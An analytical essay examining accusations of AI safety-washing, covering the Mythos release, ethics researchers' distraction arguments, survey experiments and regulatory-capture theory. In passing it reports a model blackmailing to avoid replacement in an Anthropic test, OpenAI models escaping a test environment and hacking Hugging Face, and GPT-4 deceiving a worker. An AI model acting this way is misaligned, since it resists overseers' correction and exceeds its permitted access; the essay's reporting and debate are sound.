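# Accusations of safety-washing in AI: who makes them, how well they hold up, and what false ones cost

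## What an accusation of safety-washing claims

Safety-washing means presenting talk or work as serving AI safety when it mainly serves reputation, profit or power. The word is modeled on "greenwashing", environmentalists' term for companies exaggerating how much they do for nature, and "ethics-washing", the same practice with ethical principles. *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the term after describing a butterfly preserve in California. The oil company Chevron reportedly spends little on the preserve and many millions on advertisements about it. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the word in 2018.

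On April 7, 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and declined to release it to the public. The company said that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and that the consequences could be severe. No major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily held back GPT-2 in 2019, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Anthropic instead let selected organisations use the model to look for security flaws in their own systems. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists launch partners such as Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 further organisations. It also lists up to $100 million in usage credits, $4 million for open-source security groups, and a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input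 and $125 per million of output.

An admirer could say that Anthropic delayed a profitable launch so that defenders could patch their software first, while a critic could say that the same terms gave free trials to some of the world's largest customers and got Anthropic headlines. Peter Swire, a cybersecurity professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that the announcement "was a PR success, if nothing else". Entrepreneur reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI, accused the company of regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the firms it is meant to restrain.

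Critics have since made the same complaints about AI companies' warnings in general. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, treats the warnings as advertising, because investors and customers who hear that a technology could end civilisation will assume that it can handle routine tasks such as answering email. In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of existential risk (human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI) was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that already help to kill people. Sacks expects strict rules to shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, describes all of these readings in one paragraph and rejects them all.

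The accusers have little else in common. AI ethics researchers, who study AI's present harms, such as bias, labour exploitation, surveillance and concentrated power, mostly make the complaint about distraction and advertising. Accelerationists, who want developers to build AI as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it, mostly make the complaint about capture. Safety researchers, who work on keeping AI systems under control, accuse companies of doing far less than their own warnings would require. AI companies also accuse one another. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) quotes Uljan Sharka, chief executive of the European company Domyn, calling his American rivals' safety talk "a big lie".

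A false accusation charges someone with safety-washing when their safety talk or work is sincere and substantive. The opposite error is a missed case, in which real safety-washing goes unchallenged. An observer who believes every accusation will accept many false ones, while an observer who believes none will miss many real cases.

### Three claims in one charge

People who call a statement safety-washing may mean that it is false or empty, that the speaker's conduct contradicts it, or that the speaker made it out of self-interest. They often mean all three, but evidence that would settle one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

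Whether a statement is false depends on what it describes. GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's tests and failures, included a story of the model deceiving a human worker. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) objects that OpenAI left out the prompts and interventions human testers had used to steer the model. A reader can check that objection against the record of the test without knowing why OpenAI told the story as it did.

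Emptiness is harder to establish, because people disagree about what real safety work is. *Beware safety-washing*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a company that says "safety" when it means that its models are unbiased and inoffensive. A commenter replied that making today's systems harmless is relevant to safety. The commenter added that outsiders can measure a firm's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so the term "safety-washing" could become "a bludgeon" against anyone who prefers a different approach. The post's author conceded the point. The objection is serious because a charge of emptiness often rests on a technical opinion that the accuser has not defended.

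Evidence about conduct comes from dates, budgets, releases and promises. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* that in June 2026 both companies published papers calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI development, and in the same fortnight released new flagship models and filed to go public. Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down, but Legum (2026) found no substantive sign in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* that Anthropic was reining in its own development.

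How damaging this is depends on what the companies said. Amodei asked the leading companies to coordinate on limits, and a company can want a joint slowdown while refusing to slow down alone, just as a shopkeeper can favour a Sunday closing law but open on Sundays until it passes. The contradiction is sharper where a company has bound itself. Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to what its models can do, so critics can compare the company's releases with the policy. Some conduct also counts against the accusation. OpenAI halted parts of its training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, and in August it said that some of its largest training runs were still on hold.

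Motive is the hardest of the three to establish. Evidence about it can come from internal messages, testimony from former staff, and what the speaker said before having anything to sell. People who use the word "safety-washing" also disagree about whether it requires an intention to mislead. Serazio says that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", which is a claim about their effect, not the speaker's motive.

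An accusation of safety-washing can claim that a company's warning is insincere, that it is wrong, or that the company doesn't act on it. Proving one of these doesn't prove the others. Suppose a company warns that its new model can break into hospital networks and promises not to release it. The warning may be accurate and the company may keep its promise, even though the chief executive spoke mainly to impress investors. Or she may believe the warning and act on it, but be mistaken because her staff tested the model only on networks without defences. Or the warning may be true and sincere, but the company may sell the model anyway because a rival has begun to sell a similar one.

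### From benefit to motive, and from motive to falsehood

In a typical accusation, a company issues a warning that benefits it, and the accuser infers that the company issued it for that benefit. The accuser then infers that the warning is untrue, or at least that nobody needs to act on it. Both inferences need more support than they usually get.

Accusers are often right that people who warn about AI benefit from doing so. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that people who warn of doom gain attention and can pose as the safe alternative to careless competitors, and that some may sell services that help companies comply with the laws they promote. The technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz told Big Think that asking who benefits is no conspiracy theory. The question is fair, but a benefit is evidence of a motive only to the extent that a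 speaker without that motive would have been less likely to say the same thing. A company that had built a dangerous model and honestly feared it would issue much the same warning and get the same publicity. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity". If he is right, honest and dishonest forecasters both benefit, so the benefit does little to distinguish them.

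The accusers disagree about whether Amodei's warnings benefit Anthropic. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker complained that the warnings had turned the public against AI and fed opposition to data centres, and he worried that they were making business difficult for AI companies. He said so on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, where Sacks repeated that the warnings were a strategy for regulatory capture. Both men may be right, since a company can gain influence in Washington while losing public support. Inferring Anthropic's motive from its gains therefore requires an estimate of the net gain, which hardly anyone tries to make.

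Logic textbooks have long classified the step from motive to falsehood as an argumentum ad hominem, an attack on the person in place of the argument. *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* (2006) summarises the usual scheme, in which the "circumstantial" variety alleges that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias. The textbooks condemn this as irrelevant to the merits of the position, but the paper disputes that any such fallacy exists. Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who wrote at length on these arguments, used "circumstantial ad hominem" for allegations that people's actions clash with their words, as when a parent who smokes tells a child not to. He classed allegations of self-interest separately, as arguments from bias. Accusations against AI companies can be divided the same way, into attacks on their conduct and attacks on their motives. Walton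 thought neither kind was always fallacious. He held that both can reasonably lower a speaker's credibility, and that the speaker can then restore it by answering the right questions.

A related error is the genetic fallacy, which a McGraw Hill logic glossary defines as rejecting a claim because of its origin or history. Someone commits this fallacy if they dismiss worries about existential risk because science-fiction readers were among the first to have them, whatever those readers' motives were.

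C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian apologist, named the habit "Bulverism" in an essay that Lewisiana, a reference site on his work, dates to 1941. The name comes from an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver, who at the age of five heard his father make a point about geometry and his mother reply that he only said so because he was a man. Lewis argued that you must "show that a man is wrong before you start explaining why he is ..." (reprinted in Futility Closet, 2023). His example is a man who calculates that he has plenty of money in the bank and is suspected of wishful thinking. The only way to test the suspicion is to do the sum. The man's wishes matter only if the sum is wrong, in which case they may explain his mistake.

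Lewis also saw that anyone can dismiss an opponent this way. He wrote that the Bulverist credits himself with reasons and his opponent only with causes, in a line a reader quotes in a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Sharka competes with the companies he calls liars, and Sacks is a venture capitalist in an industry that regulation would constrain. If a financial interest were enough to refute a warning, it would refute their accusations too.

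### When motive is good evidence

Lewis's rule works for the bank balance because anyone with the figures can do the sum. Much of what AI companies say can't be checked this way, because only they have the data. When a listener has to take someone's word, the speaker's honesty is part of the evidence, and so is anything that might tempt the speaker to lie. This is why courts let lawyers question witnesses about who is paying them.

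The Mythos announcement contained both sorts of claim. Anthropic said that the model had found critical flaws in every widely used operating system and web browser, but 99 per cent of the flaws were still unpatched and the company had disclosed only a fraction of them. Outsiders had only Anthropic's word for the time being, and they had good reason to discount it somewhat, given the company's interest in being believed, and to wait for the patches. The claim that Mythos was unusually good at hacking had been tested independently, because the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access and ran its own tests. The model succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73 per cent of the time, whereas no model could complete them at all before April 2025. The institute also noted that its targets had almost none of the defences found in real systems, which Martin compared to scoring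 against the world's worst goalkeeper. Someone who wants to know how dangerous Mythos was should argue about those missing defences rather than Anthropic's financial interests.

A result can still be checked when the researchers admit a motive for producing it. In one well-known exercise, Anthropic's researchers put a model in a fictional company where it faced replacement, and it resorted to blackmail. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team later told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, in a remark that Willison (2026) reproduced, that the point had been to get "results that are visceral enough to land with people", above all policymakers. Another laboratory can still run the test to see whether models behave that way under those conditions. The remark does give a sceptic a reason to look hard at how the researchers built the scenario, how many scenarios they tried, and what they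 left out of the summary. Knowing the motive helps the sceptic see where an error or omission is likely, but the sceptic still has to check whether there is one.

When nobody can check a statement, listeners may do better to consider what the speaker gives up by making it. Cheap talk is a statement that sincere and insincere speakers can make equally easily. A costly signal is an act that observers can learn from because an insincere actor would give up more by doing it than a sincere one would. A press release about responsibility is usually cheap talk, while withholding a model might be a costly signal, depending on how much revenue the company gave up.

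### How the charge becomes untestable

Critics can now find a hostile reading of almost anything an AI company does. A company looks reckless if it keeps quiet about the dangers of its models, and it can be accused of advertising if it describes them. Quanta Magazine says that stories about the failures companies volunteer in their system cards may be the best advertising money can't buy. When Anthropic withheld Mythos, Sacks saw regulatory capture. Two months later the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive questions in biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, took the release as a sign that the alarm had been overblown.

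Anthropic's position on legislation also draws criticism from opposite sides. Sacks wrote in October 2025 that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy", according to Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. A critic on the safety side asks, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, why Anthropic is consistently against the kinds of regulation that would slow everyone down. Opposing regulation hasn't spared Meta from criticism either. It has created four political action committees to fight state AI laws and planned to spend $65 million in 2026, and Platformer remarked that its position leaves little room for the voting public.

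No single accuser holds all of these views, and several of them may be correct. Sacks and the safety-side critic disagree about facts, namely which bills Anthropic backed and what those bills would have done, and a patient reader could find out which of them is nearer the truth. The trouble starts with an onlooker who keeps the whole set and reaches for whichever reading suits the day's news. This is reflexive cynicism: ascribing any safety statement to self-interest before looking at the evidence. Elementary probability shows what is wrong with it. Let S be the hypothesis that a company is merely self-interested, and W the event that it issues a warning. Then

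P(S) = P(S | W) × P(W) + P(S | not W) × P(not W).

The onlooker's initial suspicion is a weighted average of his suspicion after a warning and his suspicion after silence, so if a warning would raise it, silence must lower it. If he grows more suspicious either way, he has learned nothing from the company's behaviour and was already more suspicious than he admitted.

Safety advocates face a similar complaint. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu object in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the AI safety community offers critics no standard argument to answer. Both camps can fix this by saying in advance what would count against their views.

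Each version of the safety-washing charge implies something an outsider could observe. If Anthropic's warnings are hype, independent testers with real access should find much weaker abilities than the company announced, and the exaggeration should be greatest for frightening abilities that customers also pay for. If the warnings are a distraction, companies that talk most about extinction should do less than their quieter competitors about the harms their products cause now. If companies don't act on their warnings, one that names a danger threshold in advance should carry on as before after reaching that threshold. If the motive is purely commercial, the warnings should have begun when there was something to sell and should stop when they start to reduce sales.

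The capture charge leads to the most specific prediction. A company seeking capture should back duties that weigh more heavily on small competitors than on itself, and should oppose exempting those competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic does the reverse, and that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Anyone can check those thresholds in the texts of the bills.

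## AI ethics researchers: extinction warnings as distraction and advertising

AI ethics researchers objected to talk of extinction three years before Anthropic withheld Mythos. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023). The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models (the programs behind chatbots), but the researchers who wrote the paper objected.

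Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that they had proposed them in 2021. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they attributed the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't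 have."

The dispute grew in May 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problem regulators need to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said that the science-fiction story "distracts us from those tractable areas that we could start working on today".

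The journal Nature took their side that month in an editorial, and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, posted an extract. Nature's editors argued that if governments believe AI is an all-powerful machine, they will compete to build it, which brings the companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors also objected that talk of doom lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that the industry's letters were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation".

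Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave the fullest version of the argument in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay their workers. They also cite the contractors who do repetitive and often traumatic work labelling data to keep chatbots from producing the worst output. They contrast these harms with the AI companies' meeting with President Biden in the summer of 2023, which ended in voluntary commitments that they call toothless.

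They also attack the evidence behind the warnings. Much of it comes from company laboratories or from academics with industry funding, and the critics call a good deal of it "junk science" that nobody can reproduce. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but refused to let anyone see that data. The complaint is fair against any company that makes claims without releasing the data needed to check them.

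Their description of the technology has held up less well. Hanna and Bender compare language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and deny that they can reason, which is hard to reconcile with Mythos's results in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests. But their argument doesn't depend on that description. A man arrested because facial recognition misidentified him has the same grievance however capable language models are, and the same reason to resent a hearing that ignores cases like his.

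Critics revived the complaint in 2026. In the BBC's *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*, Bender said the companies' announcements were part of a pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she also paraphrased the companies as telling the public to look over here and "never mind the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argued that stories of rogue AI impress investors, while the greater harm is the damage the companies do to the environment.

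### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a product's claims of power and spreads them. Suppose a company boasts that its advertisements can make people buy anything, and a critic then writes a horrified book about that power. The critic disputes the morality of the product but accepts the company's claim about what it can do.

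Vinsel aimed the term mostly at critics, journalists and academics. He discussed it on Vice's podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, whose hosts admitted that their own technology desk was often fond of the kind of work it describes. In a later essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that progressive scholars decry the harms of technology but study whatever is new and hyped, even when hardly anyone uses it yet. That complaint also applies to some of the people who now borrow his term, since a scholar who spends a year rebutting predictions about superintelligence has also chosen a topic because of the hype.

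Writers on AI have since applied the term to AI companies. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones 2026) defines criti-hype as hyperbolic self-criticism that promotes the power of technology, and calls the companies' predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism". A sincere critic can commit criti-hype in Vinsel's sense by believing too much, but Jones is describing a marketing tactic, so he needs evidence of motive. His first example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who is unlikely to have been promoting Anthropic, since he had just quit the company because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity.

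In either sense, an accuser still has to show that the claims of power are exaggerated.

### How a warning could do harm

The ethics researchers' complaint includes three claims about the effects of extinction warnings. The first is that the warnings divert attention, since a committee that spends its afternoon on rogue superintelligence can't spend it on facial recognition. The second is that they help sell AI, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. The third is that people who think of AI as almost uncontrollable will come to see the companies that built it as its only possible guardians. Because all three claims are about how warnings affect an audience, researchers can test them on audiences without knowing the speaker's motive.

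Researchers have mostly tested the distraction claim. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers registered their 69 hypotheses beforehand, and nobody took part twice.

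The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Across the three experiments, participants then judged whether AI could cause various existential risks, immediate risks and benefits, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how much it would matter if it happened.

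The extinction headlines increased ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about individuals, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the effects Hoes and Gilardi report. The values in the last column are adjusted for the number of hypotheses they tested, and researchers conventionally take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

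| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

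Six of the seven effects run against the distraction argument, though only one of those six is statistically significant. The exception concerns the rating that matters most here. A distracted person may still believe that hiring software discriminates but come to see it as minor compared with the end of the world. Participants in the second study reported roughly that, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that just missed the conventional threshold for significance. The third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category, found no such drop. The drop was probably a fluke, but the paper's title is stronger than its results justify. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more carefully that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of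 alertness to present problems.

Regardless of what they had read, participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

A rating scale lets people rate every risk as worrying, though, while the distraction argument is about limited resources. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) had people choose between 18 messages about AI on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans fifteen sets of four messages and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs came first, and children also scored highly. Existential risk came last overall and was last or second-last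 for most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Early warnings of extinction moved the researchers themselves to act, so they might have wished for a different result. It suggests that extinction is a poor way to distract the public, which prefers to hear about almost anything else. But it also supports a better argument for the ethics researchers than the psychological one. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. If stories about present harms create more demand for regulation than stories about extinction do, then a campaigner or journalist who uses the public's limited patience on extinction gives up some of that demand, even if nobody becomes less concerned about bias.

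### Legislators, funders and newspapers

Whittaker's remark about hijacked attention concerned regulation, and an experiment on newspaper readers provides little evidence about that. A committee chairman may worry about biased hiring software as much as ever and still give the month's only AI hearing to extinction, and a foundation may do the same with its grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, counts the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple effect on individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

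Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) give the most careful critique of the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so readers have some reason to check the reasoning. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether talk of existential risk really leads politicians to write laws about hypothetical future systems, and they rely mostly on American examples. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. If fear of extinction had driven policy in either office, one would expect more emphasis on catastrophic risks and less on these present harms.

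The best example on the other side is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that governments naturally use international meetings for global dangers, much as climate summits put warming ahead of local air pollution. That explains the agenda, but it still left out the round table on labour exploitation that some people wanted.

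Other evidence from 2023 suggests that extinction warnings did not draw much attention away from AI's present harms. During and after the spring, when the warnings were prominent in the news, Google searches for leading AI ethics researchers and their organisations mostly held steady or rose, and several of those researchers gained Twitter followers faster than before. Gebru's institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, both received major foundation grants that year. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on the present harms of AI. A comparison sometimes made with environmentalism is weaker evidence. Warnings of catastrophic warming have hardly made the public forget air pollution, but nearly everyone who worries about the climate's present effects also worries about its future ones, whereas AI has two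 camps that disagree about whether the larger danger exists.

All of this evidence has the same flaw. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, and interest in all AI topics was rising, so searches for algorithmic bias could rise by half and still be lower than they would have been without the extinction statement. The case for distraction has the same flaw, because the rise in AI investment that critics blame on extinction warnings also followed ChatGPT. According to Swoboda and colleagues, funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and they think ChatGPT explains this growth better than the warnings do.

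A better test would track existential risk's share of attention over time. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts the AI harms that news media report into categories, including existential risk and environmental damage. Repeating such a count for each month from 2022, and doing the same for hearings, bills and research grants, could show whether existential risk took its share from bias and labour or from topics such as how to write a CV with ChatGPT. For now, the evidence suggests that extinction warnings are unlikely to have a large effect on ordinary people's concern about other AI harms, but their effect on institutions is uncertain. Swoboda and colleagues themselves accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a developer worried about bias may spend money on cleaning training data, which a developer worried about extinction may consider a waste.

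### Advertising and guardianship

Researchers have done less to test whether fear of AI helps sell it, but the Zurich experiments offer indirect evidence. People who read extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe and, in the first study, everyday harm as well. Frightening stories therefore seem to make the technology look somewhat more powerful, as Bender and Vinsel would predict. The effects were about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale after one reading. But people can easily believe a product is powerful and still want to avoid it, and the researchers didn't ask whether readers had become more willing to buy an AI subscription or shares in an AI company.

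*What is Safety* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three large chatbot developers. It found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users and governments while leaving it unclear who would answer for a failure. The companies wrote about their internal committees and called selectively for regulation. They described the risks as urgent and expanding, and their answer was more testing and gradual release, which they do themselves. The paper concludes that this language casts the companies as responsible stewards while limiting outside oversight.

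That is good evidence of how the companies want to appear, and it fits Kak's worry about who counts as an expert, but it doesn't show that readers accept the picture. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33 per cent thought they did. If the companies are trying to persuade the public that they are its only guardians, they aren't doing very well. They might be doing better with ministers and officials, who meet them more often and whom the survey didn't single out.

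### Do the critics dismiss sincere work?

Safety researchers often feel that this argument treats them as dupes or publicists. The ethics researchers can reasonably answer that they have mostly attacked effects and priorities, and have endorsed particular proposals from the other side when they liked them. The "Stochastic Parrots" authors endorsed some in the same statement where they complained of fearmongering. Gebru also signed a joint statement on AI harms alongside researchers from Google DeepMind, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*. Alondra Nelson, a former adviser to President Biden who shared that statement, quoted a working group's view that present harms and uncertain future ones both deserve urgent attention.

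They can also reply that they are the ones being ignored. In a letter that Free Press published, experts who had worked on digital rights, some of them forced into exile, wrote that they "remain marginalized" when governments consult about new technology. They said that officials treat their concerns as negligible because they describe "real and present danger and not science fiction", while former technology executives who made their money from the systems they now warn about are listened to.

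The answer doesn't cover everything the critics have written. When the "Stochastic Parrots" authors explained the pause letter, they began with the ideology of the institute behind it. They called it a "longtermist organization" (quoted in Axbom 2023), meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and associated it with visions of enhanced posthumans colonising space. They were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed the letter. But when researchers later interviewed some of the signatories for Communications of the ACM, many said that existential risk wasn't their main concern, and that they had neither expected a pause nor argued for one. They had signed because they thought companies were deploying powerful AI too fast, a worry that the letter's critics could have shared. Hanna and Bender also call corporate research on existential risk "pseudoscientific",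 which leaves little room for a researcher at one of those companies who does careful work. Scholars had already complained of "ethics bashing", a similar use of the charge of ethics-washing to dismiss ethics itself.

The dispute about attention rests on a disagreement about facts, because calling a subject a distraction assumes that it matters less than what it displaces. If there is a one in ten chance that AI kills everyone in the next few decades, a legislature that spends an afternoon on the risk has not been distracted. If the chance is negligible, the afternoon was wasted even if it displaced no other hearing. Counting headlines or grants cannot settle which estimate is right. Hanna and Bender say plainly that they think the danger is imaginary, and their opponents need to answer that claim.

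Safety and ethics researchers have had limited opportunity to debate this. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, classified them using keywords and a language model, and mapped who had written with whom. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, the co-authors worked in the same field. Of the pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random.

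Roytburg and Miller measured collaboration, not attention, but one of their counts bears on the distraction argument. Their collection has 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety has not crowded out ethics, at least at these conferences. However, three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics or security, which may inflate one count or the other.

They also describe the links between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 5 per cent of authors lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between the two camps. But the figure is almost as high, at 86.4 per cent, when they shuffle the labels at random, and most research networks depend on a few well-connected people. Also, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers in the collection had used the vocabulary of both fields.

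## Accelerationists: safety advocacy as a bid for regulatory capture

Accelerationists agree with the AI ethics researchers that extinction warnings benefit the companies that issue them, but they expect the benefit to come through legislation. They argue that frightened voters demand strict rules, the largest AI companies help write them, and smaller rivals can't afford to comply. The economic theory behind this suspicion is much older than the AI industry.

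### Why an industry might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, rather than governments imposing it to protect the public. Companies lack the government's power to compel people, so an industry has good reason to want that power used on its behalf. It may want subsidies, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, or rules that hamper substitutes for its product, as butter producers would like to suppress margarine.

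Stigler thought a barrier to entry was usually worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start up since Congress created the board in 1938.

Stigler also looked for industry influence in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let trucks that served only one railway station carry 14,000 pounds, but limited trucks that served two or more, and therefore competed with the trains, to 7,000 pounds. Across the states, he found stricter limits where railway journeys were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good.

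Stigler's evidence did not fully support his thesis. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that a sparsely populated state would have not only long railway journeys but also emptier roads, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. Legislators who cared only about safety might therefore have set much the same weight limits. Stigler also assumed that private and public interests conflict, but a rule can enrich an industry and still leave the public better off than no rule would. And within about a decade of his paper, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which was hard to reconcile with the theory that regulation is a barrier industries obtain and keep. Capture does happen, but anyone who alleges it has to show that it happened with the rule in question.

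Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, and that governments often favour them. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest 3.8 per cent. An exemption for small AI companies therefore doesn't rule out capture, since a large company might concede it to get a law passed. But each concession weakens the barrier to competitors that would make the law useful to the large company.

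### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler thought industries often get the rules they want because they have a lot at stake, while most voters have little reason to learn about the proposals. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, showed how moral arguments can help industries get those rules. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The Baptists' moral argument gave politicians who took the bootleggers' money a respectable reason to pass the laws.

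The theory allows for the Baptists to be sincere, and even right about the harm drink does. Their sincerity makes them more useful to the bootleggers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise says that such alliances "need not be cynical".

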